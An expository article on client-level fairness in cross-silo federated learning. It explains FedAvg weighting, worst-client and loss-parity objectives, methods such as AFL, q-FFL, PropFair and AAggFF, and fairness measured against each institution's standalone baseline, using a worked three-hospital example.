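# Client-level fairness in federated learning between institutions

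## Federated learning between institutions, and how it can serve some of them badly

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on the records of several owners while each owner keeps its records to itself. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, since much of what people type and photograph is too private to copy to a data centre. Hospitals would also like better models for reading scans, and banks better models for detecting fraud, but privacy law or commercial caution often keeps them from pooling their data. When the participants are organisations, researchers call the method cross-silo federated learning, where a silo is a store of data that stays with its owner. Each participant is called a client. A cross-silo federation usually has at most a hundred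 clients (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022, *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*), while a federation of phones can have millions.

All clients normally receive the same model, which may not suit them equally well. Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, trained a model on records from 49 American hospitals to predict which patients would die in hospital, then tested it on each hospital's own patients. They measured the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as more at risk than a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC ranged from 0.772 at the worst-served hospital to 0.871 at the best-served. Chance could explain much of that spread, because some of the hospitals had only about 25 deaths to test on. Client-level fairness is the general term for requirements on how a model's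 performance is distributed across clients.

### One round of training

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, hold 8,000, 1,800 and 200 patient records and want a model that predicts from a record whether the patient has a certain disease. They agree on a server to coordinate the work, which one of the hospitals or an outside company may run. Under FedAvg (federated averaging), the standard method, one round goes as follows.

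1. The server sends the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters, to all three hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records. It splits them into small batches, adjusts the parameters a little after each batch so as to reduce the error, and goes through all its records one or more times. One full pass is an epoch.
3. Each hospital sends its changed parameters back. The records stay where they are.
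4. The server averages the three sets of parameters, weighting each hospital by its share of the records: 0.80 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.02 for C. The average is the model for the next round.

Tertulino and colleagues ran 50 such rounds. The hospitals also had to share a few summary figures, such as the mean of each laboratory value, so that they all scaled their data the same way.

For a model with parameters $w$, the objective behind this procedure is

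$$\min_w \; \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n} L_k(w), \qquad L_k(w) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in \text{client } k} \ell_i(w),$$

where $n_k$ is the number of records at client $k$, $n$ is the total, and $\ell_i(w)$ is the error of the model on record $i$. $L_k$ is the local loss, the average error on one client's own data. If one multiplies this out, the $n_k$ cancels, and what remains is the average error over all 10,000 records, exactly as if they lay in one pile. Every patient counts the same, which is a defensible kind of fairness in its own right. But the hospitals have vanished from the objective except through their size, and nothing in it resists a model that works badly at C. Cutting C's error rate by ten percentage points improves the average by 0.2 points. So does cutting A's by a quarter of a point.

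Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, point out that FedAvg favours clients with large datasets in two ways. Their models get more weight in the average, and they train more between averages. With batches of 20 records, one epoch means 400 adjustments at A, 90 at B and 10 at C, so A's copy of the model moves much further towards what suits A before the server averages it in.

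Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, worked out what this does to the result. If client $k$ makes $\tau_k$ local steps per round, FedAvg converges towards the solution of a different problem from the one above, in which the client's weight is

$$\frac{n_k \tau_k}{\sum_j n_j \tau_j}.$$

When all clients run the same number of epochs with the same batch size, $\tau_k$ is proportional to $n_k$, so the effective weight grows with the square of the number of records. For the three hospitals, it is about 95.1% for A, 4.8% for B and 0.06% for C, although C holds 2% of the records. These figures assume small, plain gradient steps. With larger steps, A's copy of the model may reach the minimum of its own loss early, after which further steps hardly change it, and the distortion is milder. Wang and colleagues also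 proposed a remedy, FedNova, in which the server divides each client's update by its number of steps before averaging. This restores the weights 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, which still favour the hospitals with more records.

The other federation that Tertulino and colleagues built, from 12 care units of a single Boston hospital, is a real example of this imbalance. The emergency department had 78.7% of the hospital stays and made more than 1,500 local steps a round. FedAvg's validation score, pooled over all units, peaked at around the seventh round and then declined steadily. In the federation of 49 hospitals, where none had more than 5.5% of the stays, the score kept rising almost to the end. Tertulino and colleagues attribute the difference to the dominance of one client. However, the pooled score cannot show which units did worse as a result, and most of the patients in the pool came from the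 emergency department.

### Institutions as clients

Much of the research on federated learning assumes that the clients are phones, and some of its assumptions fail for hospitals. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes typical cross-silo federations as having 2 to 100 clients, which are almost always available and which the server can identify individually. A federation of phones may have up to ten billion devices, of which only a fraction are reachable at a given moment, and each will probably take part in a task just once. A hospital can join every round and report its own loss each time. Much of the fairness literature on phones deals with which clients are picked for a round, and some of it calls this client-level fairness. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, a survey by Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026),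 uses "client-level fairness" to mean equitable participation and "performance distribution fairness" to mean evenness of results. When three hospitals all take part in every round, participation is hardly an issue, and client-level fairness is about results.

Institutions may also compete for the same customers, and Avent and colleagues describe the worry that a rival who contributes little will receive the same model. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on federated learning projects at hospitals, banks, software platforms and research groups. Clients wanted to benefit equally, or at least fairly, and when they discussed differences in data, they often meant volume. Those with more data complained that clients with the least or the poorest data stand to gain the most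 from a shared model. Kuo and colleagues report that, as a result, federations tend to form under contract between organisations of similar size.

*Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026), a small simulation, gives some support to the complaint. The smallest hospital, with 98 patients, gained 8.4 percentage points of accuracy over training alone, and the largest, with 242, gained 3.8. Even if all 98 patients had been test cases, 8.4 points would be about eight people, so the exact figures are not very reliable. It is still plausible that the smallest hospital gained more, because a hospital with few records has the most to learn from others. Such a hospital can gain a lot from joining and still get the worst results in the federation.

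The most important difference for fairness between federated learning on phones and between institutions is who bears the model's errors. A phone's owner supplies the data and also receives the predictions. A hospital applies the model to patients, and a bank applies it to loan applicants. These people did not join the federation and cannot leave it, and the institution may be content with a model that fails some of them.

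### Groups of people, and the example in numbers

That possibility is the subject of group fairness, a requirement on how a model's errors or decisions differ between demographic groups. Each client may hold data on several groups, which may also appear at other clients. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) warns against assuming that each client belongs to a single group, as one might when the clients are phones. Two very common definitions of group fairness use $S$ for the group a person belongs to (0 or 1), $Y$ for the true outcome and $\hat{Y}$ for the model's prediction, with 1 meaning that the patient has the disease.

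Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1).$$

Equalised odds requires the same rates among people whose true outcome is the same. Let $r_s(y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, S=s)$ be the share of people that the model flags in group $s$, counting only those with true outcome $y$. The requirement is then

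$$r_0(1) = r_1(1) \quad \text{and} \quad r_0(0) = r_1(0).$$

Equalised odds requires the model to catch the same proportion of the sick in both groups and to raise false alarms for the same proportion of the healthy. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) credits this definition to Hardt, Price and Srebro and explains its appeal. If the disease is more common in group 1, a perfect predictor flags a larger share of that group, so it violates demographic parity but still satisfies equalised odds.

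Now the three hospitals have different mixes of patients. Group 1 makes up 10% of the records at A, 30% at B and 80% at C. The shared model errs on 10% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 at all three hospitals.

| Hospital | Records | Share of group 1 | Errors in group 0 | Errors in group 1 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 10% | 720 of 7,200 | 240 of 800 | 12% |
| B | 1,800 | 30% | 126 of 1,260 | 162 of 540 | 16% |
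| C | 200 | 80% | 4 of 40 | 48 of 160 | 26% |
| All records | 10,000 | 15% | 850 of 8,500 | 450 of 1,500 | 13% |

The error rate here stands in for the local loss. (Training uses a smoother measure of error, but the averages are calculated in the same way.) FedAvg minimises the weighted average in the last row, 13%, which is close to A's result because A supplies four fifths of the records. This figure would be an accurate summary of the model's overall performance, but it gives almost no information about how well the model works for C's patients. If each hospital counts equally, the average is 18%.

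The groups' error rates differ by 20 percentage points. The table does not show whether the model also violates equalised odds, because that depends on how the errors divide into missed cases and false alarms, and on how common the disease is in each group.

### Where uneven results come from

In the example, the model's performance differs between hospitals only because their mix of patient groups differs, since it performs equally well on a given group at every hospital. In real federations, several causes combine, and distinguishing them is useful because they need different remedies.

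A difference in data volume is the most visible cause, but it does no harm by itself. If C's 200 patients were a random draw from the same population as A's, a model that suited A would suit C equally well on average, whatever C's weight. McMahan and colleagues state this formally, noting that when records are assigned to clients at random, the expected local loss equals the overall loss. Size matters when clients also differ in some other way, because the average then gives little weight to what is distinctive about the smaller clients' data.

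The number of records is also not always a good measure of how informative a client's data is. *FL-MedSegBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of medical imaging data from different institutions and devices, includes a prostate task with six sites. The site with the most images has 468 from 19 patients. Another has 384 images from 30 patients, but FedAvg gives it less weight.

Composition covers the mix of patients and how often the outcome occurs. Across the 49 hospitals studied by Tertulino and colleagues, the share of patients who died ranged from 5.3% to 17.5%. In Avent and colleagues' terms, these are differences in the distribution of the features, $P(x)$, or of the labels, $P(y)$. If the features relate to the outcome in the same way everywhere, so that $P(y \mid x)$ is shared, a single model can in principle be right for every institution.

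Data quality also differs between institutions. The six prostate sites used scanners from three manufacturers. One oncologist told Kuo and colleagues that hospitals' CT scans differ even in how long technicians wait between injections of contrast dye. Missing values, coarse images and wrong diagnoses in the record all raise a client's loss. Training cannot remove all of that loss, because where the recorded outcomes are partly noise, even the best possible model will often fail to predict them. A high loss at such a hospital may therefore be due more to its records than to neglect by the federation.

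The hardest case is when $P(y \mid x)$ differs between institutions, so that the same features go with different outcomes. Laboratory tests are a likely source of this difference. Tertulino and colleagues gave their model a marker for every test that doctors had not ordered, reasoning that the absence of a test is informative. If one hospital orders a lactate test for everybody and another only for patients who look gravely ill, a missing lactate value means something different at each, and no single rule is correct for both. Avent and colleagues judge that some form of personalisation, meaning a separate model or part of a model for each client, may be essential when $P(y \mid x)$ differs.

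These causes are easy to tell apart in a simulated federation, but Kuo and colleagues found that outside simulations it is difficult to attribute a model's poor performance to differences between clients' data at all. Tertulino and colleagues let each client train the finished model for one more epoch on its own records. The pooled AUC rose by at most 0.002 among the 49 hospitals, but by 0.010 to 0.024 among the care units for six of the seven training methods. The hospitals' small gain suggests, indirectly, that their features and outcomes were related in much the same way, though a single epoch is a weak test.

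### Equal in what respect?

Concern for fairness to the institutions themselves is common in medicine. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (Mir, Abbas and Lee, 2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2020 to 2024 and found that 19 addressed client-level fairness, while 22 addressed fairness between groups defined by attributes such as race, age or sex. Only 32 dealt with fairness at all, so at least nine must have addressed both kinds. The review included only studies that discuss ethics, so the share concerned with client-level fairness is surely below half among healthcare federations at large. Only five of the 38 studies involved actual clinical deployment.

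Mir and colleagues state the principle behind the client-level work as follows: institutions deserve models that perform equitably for their patients, whatever the institution's size or resources. The usual measures were the variance of performance across clients, the accuracy at the worst-served client, and the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. All three compare the hospitals' absolute scores, which is only one of the possible comparisons. C's error rate of 26% looks bad next to A's 12%. It may look good next to what C could achieve with its own 200 records, and generous given that C contributed 2% of the data. Within the same patient group, C's patients do exactly as well as A's. People who train for the worst-served client, who want every hospital to gain from joining, or who want rewards to follow contributions can all call their aim fairness between institutions,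 but they disagree about the respect in which institutions should be equal.

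## Equal performance and protection of the worst-served institution

Most work on client-level fairness compares the local losses as they stand, without asking what a hospital could have achieved alone or how much data it brought. One version of this comparison is loss parity, the requirement that the local losses be equal or nearly so. Erraji and colleagues define it by the variance. A model with parameters $w$ satisfies $\varepsilon$-loss parity over $K$ clients if

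$$\mathrm{Var}\big(L_1(w), \dots, L_K(w)\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ the losses must be identical. The other version, worst-client fairness, looks only at the highest local loss and requires it to be as low as any available model can make it:

$$\min_w \; \max_k \; L_k(w).$$

The two often go together, because helping the worst-served client tends to narrow the spread. But a model can easily satisfy one and fail the other. Suppose the three hospitals can choose among three models. The first is the FedAvg model from the example, which errs on 10% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. The second errs on 30% of both groups. The third errs on 14% of group 0 and 24% of group 1, which gives C an error rate of 22%, the lowest of the three.

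| Model | A | B | C | Variance (squared points) | Highest | All records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (FedAvg) | 12% | 16% | 26% | 52 | 26% | 13% |
| Second | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| Third | 15% | 17% | 22% | 13 | 22% | 15.5% |

The second model satisfies loss parity perfectly, but every hospital does worse with it than with FedAvg. The third satisfies worst-client fairness but leaves a seven-point gap between A and C. Whether it also satisfies loss parity depends on $\varepsilon$, and the definition does not specify how to choose it. Compared with FedAvg, the third model makes 8 fewer errors at C, but 18 more at B and 240 more at A.

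Few researchers want exact equality. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, call one model fairer than another if its accuracy is more uniform across clients, but they say that identical accuracy makes no sense when clients' data vary so much. Wang, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *CRAFT*, add that a small spread is uninformative if all clients have low accuracy, so they compare spreads only between models with similar averages. That condition would rule out the second model. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) instead judges models by their worst-served client, and describes this standard as narrower than algorithmic fairness in general.

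### Agnostic federated learning

Worst-client fairness entered the field with Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*. They started from a doubt about the average that FedAvg minimises. Its weights reflect who supplied the training records, which may not match who will use the model. Hospital A might hold 80% of the records only because it digitised its archive ten years before the others. Mohri and colleagues therefore treat the right weights as unknown and train for the least favourable ones:

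$$\min_w \; \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \; \sum_k \lambda_k L_k(w).$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and sum to 1, and $\Lambda$ is the set of weightings to guard against. If $\Lambda$ contains every possible weighting, the maximum puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, and the formula becomes worst-client fairness.

Mohri and colleagues describe the problem as a game. A learner chooses the model to make the weighted loss small, and an adversary, which they call nature, chooses the weights to make it large. Their algorithm, usually known as AFL, alternates between the two players. First it adjusts the parameters as in ordinary training, with each client's gradient (the direction in which its loss rises fastest) weighted by $\lambda_k$. Then it adds to each $\lambda_k$ a multiple of that client's loss, and subtracts the same amount from all of them so that they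 again sum to 1. (It sets any weight that would turn negative to zero.)

In the example, suppose the adversary starts from the shares of records, 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, and the multiple is 1. Adding the losses gives 0.92, 0.34 and 0.28, which sum to 1.54. Subtracting 0.18 from each makes them sum to 1 again and gives 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. This one step raises C's weight from 2% to 10%. The weight keeps rising as long as C's loss is above the plain average of the three, which gives C a real influence on the model the learner fits. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one, Mohri and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps the worst-case loss is within a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the best attainable.

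An experiment with AFL used census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. One client held the 413 people with a doctorate and the other held the remaining 32,148. Standard training reached an accuracy of 69.6% on the doctorate holders and 82.2% on the others, while AFL reached 71.5% and 80.2%. The small client gained about two points, and the other client, 78 times as large, lost two. Utilitarians and defenders of the worst-off disagree about whether that is a good trade-off. However, a model trained on the doctorate holders alone scored 73.6% on them, so the client that AFL was protecting would have done better by itself. Neither loss parity nor worst-client fairness checks whether a client would be better off training alone.

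AFL also has a statistical weakness, which Mohri and colleagues spelled out themselves. Their bound on the difference between training loss and true loss contains a term that grows with

$$\sum_k \frac{\lambda_k^2}{n_k}.$$

If the weights equal the shares of records, this sum is 1/10,000 for the three hospitals, the same as for a single dataset of 10,000 records. If the adversary puts all the weight on C, the sum is 1/200, and the guarantee is only as good as one for a model trained on 200 patients. Mohri and colleagues therefore penalize weights that are far from the shares of records, which makes the estimate more reliable but protects C less. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) addresses the same problem for phones, each of which has only a few hundred samples, by pooling many clients into larger domains and protecting the worst domain. This suits hospitals less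 well, because pooling C with B would make the estimate more stable but hide how the model performs at C, the hospital that needs protection.

*Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) also assumes that the population the model will serve is a mixture of the clients' populations in unknown proportions, which may differ from the clients' shares of the records.

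### A dial between the average and the worst case

Li and colleagues objected that AFL is rigid, because it attends to the single worst client and nothing else. They borrowed an idea from wireless networks, where engineers divide bandwidth among users and can tune how much they favour the users with the slowest connections. Their objective, q-fair federated learning or q-FFL, is

$$\min_w \; \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1} \, L_k(w)^{q+1},$$

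where $p_k = n_k/n$ is the client's share of the records and $q \ge 0$ sets the strength of the correction. Differentiating gives

$$\sum_k p_k \, L_k(w)^q \, \nabla L_k(w),$$

so client $k$'s gradient has the weight $p_k L_k^q$ in place of FedAvg's $p_k$. At $q = 0$ the two are the same. As $q$ grows, the client with the highest loss dominates and the objective approaches AFL's.

For the three hospitals, with the error rate as the loss, the weights at $q = 1$ are proportional to 0.80 × 0.12, 0.18 × 0.16 and 0.02 × 0.26. This gives C about 4% of the weight, compared with 2% at $q = 0$. At $q = 5$, C has about 38%, A 32% and B 30%. At $q = 10$, C has 92%. These weights are calculated from the FedAvg model's error rates and change as training proceeds. If training reached the third model in the table, with error rates of 15%, 17% and 22%, C's weight at $q = 5$ would fall to about 11%.

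Li and colleagues also gave a training method, q-FedAvg. Each client trains locally as in FedAvg, then scales its update by its loss raised to the power $q$, $L_k^q$. Raising the losses to a power changes how steep the objective is, so the step size would normally need separate tuning for every value of $q$. To avoid this, they use the step size tuned at $q = 0$ to derive a bound on the steepness, and the server divides the combined update by that bound.

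On vehicle-classification data from a sensor network, q-FedAvg with $q = 5$ raised the average accuracy of the worst-served tenth of clients from 43.0% to 69.9%. The best-served tenth fell from 95.7% to 94.0%, and the overall average barely changed. Gains on the other datasets were smaller. On synthetic data, for example, the worst-served tenth rose from 18.8% to 31.1%, and the overall average fell by almost two points. The suitable value of $q$ ranged from 0.001 to 5 across four datasets, so a federation cannot rely on a value published for other data. Li and colleagues suggest training with several values and choosing among the resulting models afterwards, and they note that each client could make its own choice.

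*Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* also repeats the census experiment. With a well-chosen $q$, q-FFL reached 74.4% accuracy on the doctorate holders, against 73.0% for AFL, the method designed to maximise it. AFL's result varied by about two points between runs, so this is weak evidence that q-FFL is better at AFL's own task. It does suggest that the softer objective loses little accuracy for this group.

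A simpler correction is to weight every client equally, whatever its size. Li and colleagues found that this often produced more uniform accuracy than q-FFL on the training data but less uniform accuracy on the test data. They argue that fixed equal weights let the model overfit to clients with very few records, whereas q-FFL reduces a client's weight once its loss is small.

### Later rules for choosing the weights

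This line of work began with AFL and q-FFL, which researchers still use as baselines. Several later methods also have the server give more weight to clients with higher losses, but they calculate the weights from the losses differently.

Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning*, took theirs from bargaining theory. Their method, PropFair, gives each client a utility $M - L_k$, where $M$ is a constant larger than the losses, and maximises the product of the utilities:

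$$\max_w \; \prod_k \big(M - L_k(w)\big)^{p_k}.$$

A product is small if any one factor is close to zero, so a model that leaves one client with almost nothing scores badly however well it serves the rest. John Nash proposed the same product in 1950 as the solution to a bargaining problem. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and client $k$'s gradient then has a weight proportional to $p_k/(M - L_k)$.

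"Proportional" here refers to relative changes in utility, not to rewarding clients in proportion to the data they bring. A model is proportionally fair if no other model would give the clients a positive average percentage change in utility. With $M = 1$ and the error rate as the loss, a hospital's utility is its accuracy. Moving from the FedAvg model to the third model in the table changes A's accuracy by −3.4%, B's by −1.2% and C's by +5.4%, in relative terms. The unweighted average of these changes is +0.3%, which favours the switch. But PropFair normally sets the weights $p_k$ by each client's number of records, as FedAvg does, and the weighted average is −2.8%, which counts against the switch that would help C.

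The table below compares the rules, including TERM (tilted empirical risk minimisation), a 2020 method with an exponential weight. The last column shows each rule applied to the losses of the FedAvg model.

| Method | Client $k$'s weight is proportional to | C's weight |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | $p_k$ | 2% |
| TERM, $t = 10$ | $p_k e^{t L_k}$ | 7% |
| PropFair, $M = 0.3$ | $p_k / (M - L_k)$ | 8% |
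| q-FFL, $q = 5$ | $p_k L_k^q$ | 38% |
| AFL, at the maximum | 1 for the highest loss, 0 for the rest | 100% |

The three rules in the middle each have a constant, and the choice of constant matters at least as much as the choice of rule. For example, PropFair with $M = 1$ would give C only 2.3%.

*Pursuing Overall Welfare in Federated Learning through Sequential Decision Making* (Hahn, Kim and Lee, 2024) showed that all of these rules are cases of one procedure. In each round the server starts from weights $p_k$, receives a signal $r_k$ from each client, and sets the new weights in proportion to $p_k e^{r_k}$. A signal of zero gives FedAvg, and a signal of $q \log L_k$ gives q-FFL, because then $e^{r_k} = L_k^q$.

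Written this way, the rules belong to online decision making, the theory of repeated choices under feedback, and by its standards they have obvious flaws. At the start of every round, the server returns to the shares of records and discards all earlier information about which clients do badly. This is wasteful because the server receives only one number per client per round. The step size is also fixed and arbitrary.

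To fix this, Hahn and colleagues built AAggFF, which treats the server as an investor who divides money among $K$ assets each day. The clients' losses serve as the returns, so a good portfolio puts its money on the clients with the highest losses. The server first divides each loss by the round's average and maps the result into a fixed range, so that one extreme value cannot distort the weights. For the three hospitals, the ratios to the average are 0.67, 0.89 and 1.44. The server then chooses weights based on all the rounds so far.

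There are separate versions for phones and for institutions. The cross-silo version, AAggFF-S, assumes that all clients take part in every round, and uses an algorithm called the online Newton step. Its computing cost per round grows with the cube of the number of clients, which is trivial for three hospitals and hopeless for a million phones. Theorists judge such algorithms by their regret, the difference between the total penalty for the weights actually chosen and the total for the best fixed weights in hindsight. For AAggFF-S, Hahn and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds

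$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 2 L_\infty K \left(1 + \log\left(1 + \frac{T}{16K}\right)\right),$$

where $L_\infty$ is a constant that depends on the range into which the server squeezes the losses. For three hospitals the bound is about $10.3\,L_\infty$ after 50 rounds and $20.6\,L_\infty$ after 500. Per round, it falls from 0.21 to 0.04 times $L_\infty$. The version for phones has a bound that grows with $\sqrt{T \log K}$, faster in the number of rounds and slower in the number of clients. Both bounds concern the server's choice of weights, given the losses it saw. They do not promise that the finished model will treat the clients evenly.

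Hahn and colleagues compared the methods on three small federations. The methods differed most clearly on skin-lesion images held by six clients. A prediction counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the model's five highest-ranked diagnoses.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst client |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| AFL | 87.4% | 68.2% |
| q-FedAvg | 41.6% | 20.4% |
| TERM | 87.9% | 77.3% |
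| PropFair | 83.9% | 58.4% |
| AAggFF-S | 89.8% | 85.2% |

AAggFF-S did best. Three methods built to help the worst client left it worse off than FedAvg did, although AFL's deficit is well within the variation between runs. One of the three, PropFair, had achieved the best results for the worst tenth of clients in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so success in one federation evidently does not always carry over to another.

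The methods performed similarly in the other two federations, one of seven clients with bank records and one of eleven clients with medical text. On the medical text, the worst client's AUC was between 0.35 and 0.42 under every method, which is worse than guessing, so there is little point in asking which method is fairest there.

### Correcting the update instead of the weights

Some newer methods leave the weights unchanged and use the direction of each client's update instead. *CRAFT* defines a conflict as a negative inner product between a client's update and the combined update, which means that, to a first approximation, the combined update raises that client's loss. CRAFT starts from the previous round's update and makes the smallest change that gives it a positive inner product with every client's current update.

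*FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026) starts from the FedAvg update instead. The server keeps this update if it gives every client a minimum amount of progress, and otherwise finds the nearest direction that does. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the average points in the same direction as A's update, (1, 0), while C's update points towards (−0.6, 0.8). C's progress, measured as the inner product of the step with C's direction, is −0.6, so the FedAvg step would harm C. If the required progress is 0.1, the nearest acceptable direction is (0.58, 0.56). The server then stretches this vector to the length of the original update. A's progress is now 0.72, down from 1 under FedAvg, and C's is 0.12, up from −0.6.

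Irshaid and colleagues tested the method in 18 combinations of dataset, participation and differences between clients. It had the highest overall accuracy in all of them and the highest accuracy for the worst-performing tenth of clients in nearly all. Its spread between clients was competitive but not always the smallest. This fits the design, which requires each round to help every client a little, as estimated from the local gradients, but doesn't require equal losses or the lowest possible maximum loss. The method therefore avoids much of the sacrifice that comes with the older objectives.

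### Levelling down

The main objection to loss parity is that one can achieve it by making the better-served clients worse. Erraji and colleagues give the argument in its exact form. Let $L_k^*$ be the lowest loss that any model of the chosen kind can reach on client $k$'s data. If a model satisfies exact loss parity, all the local losses equal some number $c$. No client's loss can be below its own minimum, so $c \ge L_k^*$ for every $k$, and therefore

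$$L_k(w) \;\ge\; \max_{j} L_j^* \quad \text{for every client } k.$$

Exact parity requires every client to have an error rate at least as high as the client with the hardest data would have under a model made for it alone. In the example, no model gets C's error rate below 22%. Parity would therefore raise A's error rate from 12% to at least 22%, adding at least 800 errors, and B's from 16% to at least 22%, adding at least another 108. If C's minimum is high because its diagnoses contain many recording mistakes, these additional errors at A and B do not help C's patients.

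According to *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), strict equality requires keeping an equal distribution even when an unequal one would make everyone better off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to strict egalitarianism.

How much of this applies to a training method depends on how it pursues equality. A method that penalizes the variance of the losses can lower its objective by raising A's loss. For example, if the objective is the plain average of the three hospitals' error rates plus a constant times their variance, then once the constant exceeds about 31, error rates of 22% at all three score better than 15%, 17% and 22%, although no hospital gains. The objectives of q-FFL, TERM and PropFair rise whenever one client's loss rises and the others stay the same, so they never rank a model above another that is at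 least as good for every client and better for some. These methods may still make A worse off, but only if another client improves.

Defenders of worst-client fairness have a similar reply. Mohri and colleagues point out that their objective lets other clients keep better results as long as these do not affect the loss of the worst-off client. In the third model in the table, for example, A stays at 15% while C has the lowest error rate it can get.

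This answers the objection to equality as such, but the objective only allows lower errors for A and B and does not reward them, because the maximum of 15%, 17% and 22% is the same as that of 22%, 22% and 22%. While C is the worst-served client, AFL's adversary moves weight away from A and B. If it removes all their weight, nothing in the training keeps their losses down until one of them becomes the worst-served. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) closes this gap for demographic groups, and the same idea works for hospitals. Among all models that minimise the highest error, its method chooses those that minimise the second highest, then the third, and so on. The paper uses an approximate version of this criterion because training never finds the exact minimum, and tolerating a slightly greater highest error can greatly change how low the second highest can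 go.

The harder case is when helping the worst-off client harms the others. Worst-client fairness then accepts any decline in performance at A for any gain at C, provided that A does not become the worst. In the example, that means 258 additional errors at A and B to avoid 8 at C. This is defensible if C's patients have nowhere else to go and the model really does serve them worse than it could, but difficult to defend if C's loss is mostly noise. Erraji and colleagues illustrate the problem of noise with two clients and a linear model, where AFL favours the client with the noisier data and serves the other poorly. They conclude that one should compare each client's loss with the lowest it could reach on its own data.

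### Equal losses in training, unequal results for patients

All the reweighting methods above respond to the training loss, but patients are affected by errors on new cases. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training loss and error on new cases diverge in *From Optimization to Generalization*. They divided brain scans among 20 simulated institutions, added noise to the images at four of them, and trained models to recognise types of bleeding. Then they tested the models on clean and noisy scans.

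FedAvg reached an accuracy of 76.8% on clean scans and 53.7% on noisy ones. AFL, which was meant to protect the institutions with noisy scans, reached 55.1% and 46.7%, so it made both kinds of institution worse off. It was also less accurate than FedAvg on both clean and noisy skin images. AFL's results varied by seven points or more between runs, but the drop on clean images is too large for this variation to explain. Other fairness methods, including q-FedAvg, improved accuracy on the noisy scans but usually lowered it somewhat on the clean ones.

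Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to the shape of the loss around the trained model. They call a minimum sharp if a small change in the parameters makes the loss rise steeply. A model at a sharp minimum fits the training records closely and tends to do worse on new ones. When the server pushes hard to reduce the loss of a few institutions with little data, it may drive the model into a sharp minimum for them, where their training loss looks as good as that of the other institutions.

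The paper's own method, FedISM, trains each client towards flatter minima and gives more weight to clients whose minima are sharp. It reached 77.5% accuracy on clean scans and 64.5% on noisy ones, better than FedAvg on both. Adding the flatness training to FedAvg and the five other fairness methods raised accuracy on noisy scans by 1.0 to 3.6 points for every method except AFL. This supports the explanation, although sharpness is probably not AFL's only problem.

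The danger is greatest for a hospital like C, because a large neural network can memorise its 200 records. If C's training error fell to 5% while A's and B's stayed at 12% and 16%, q-FFL with $q = 5$ would cut C's weight to less than 0.02%, even though its new patients were still getting the worst predictions. The server could calculate the weights from records that the clients keep out of training, but C has very few to spare.

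## Fairness measured against what each institution could do alone

C's error rate of 26% is the highest of the three hospitals, but it may still be far lower than anything C could achieve with its own 200 records. To take this into account, Erraji and colleagues compare clients by their loss gaps instead of their losses:

$$r_k(w) = L_k(w) - L_k^*,$$

where $L_k^*$ is the lowest loss that client $k$ could reach with its own data alone. A client with a positive gap would do better outside the federation, and a client with a negative gap gains from it. Suppose that A, B and C, each training alone, would err on 11%, 17% and 35% of new patients. The FedAvg model errs on 12%, 16% and 26%, so the gaps are +1, −1 and −9 percentage points. C has the worst results and gains the most. A has the best results and is the only hospital that loses by joining. For A, one point means 80 additional errors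 in 8,000 patients.

One requirement on these gaps is loss gap parity, which Erraji and colleagues define by the variance, as they do loss parity:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(r_1(w), \dots, r_K(w)\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

Another criterion is the no-harm condition, $r_k(w) \le 0$ for every client. Game theorists call this individual rationality. *Models of fairness in federated learning* (2021) applies the term to whole federations, calling a coalition individually rational if each member prefers being in it to learning alone.

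Neither requirement implies the other. If every hospital had a gap of +5 points, loss gap parity would hold, although all three would be better off alone. Gaps of −1, −1 and −9 satisfy the no-harm condition but are far from equal. The table applies both requirements to the three models the hospitals could choose from.

| Model | Gap at A | Gap at B | Gap at C | Variance of gaps | Variance of losses |
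|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (FedAvg) | +1 | −1 | −9 | 28 | 52 |
| Second | +19 | +13 | −5 | 156 | 0 |
| Third | +4 | 0 | −13 | 79 | 13 |

The two variances rank the models in opposite orders. The third model gives C the lowest error rate it can get, but this moves away from loss gap parity because C was already the hospital that gained most. All three models violate the no-harm condition at A.

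### Two meanings of the baseline

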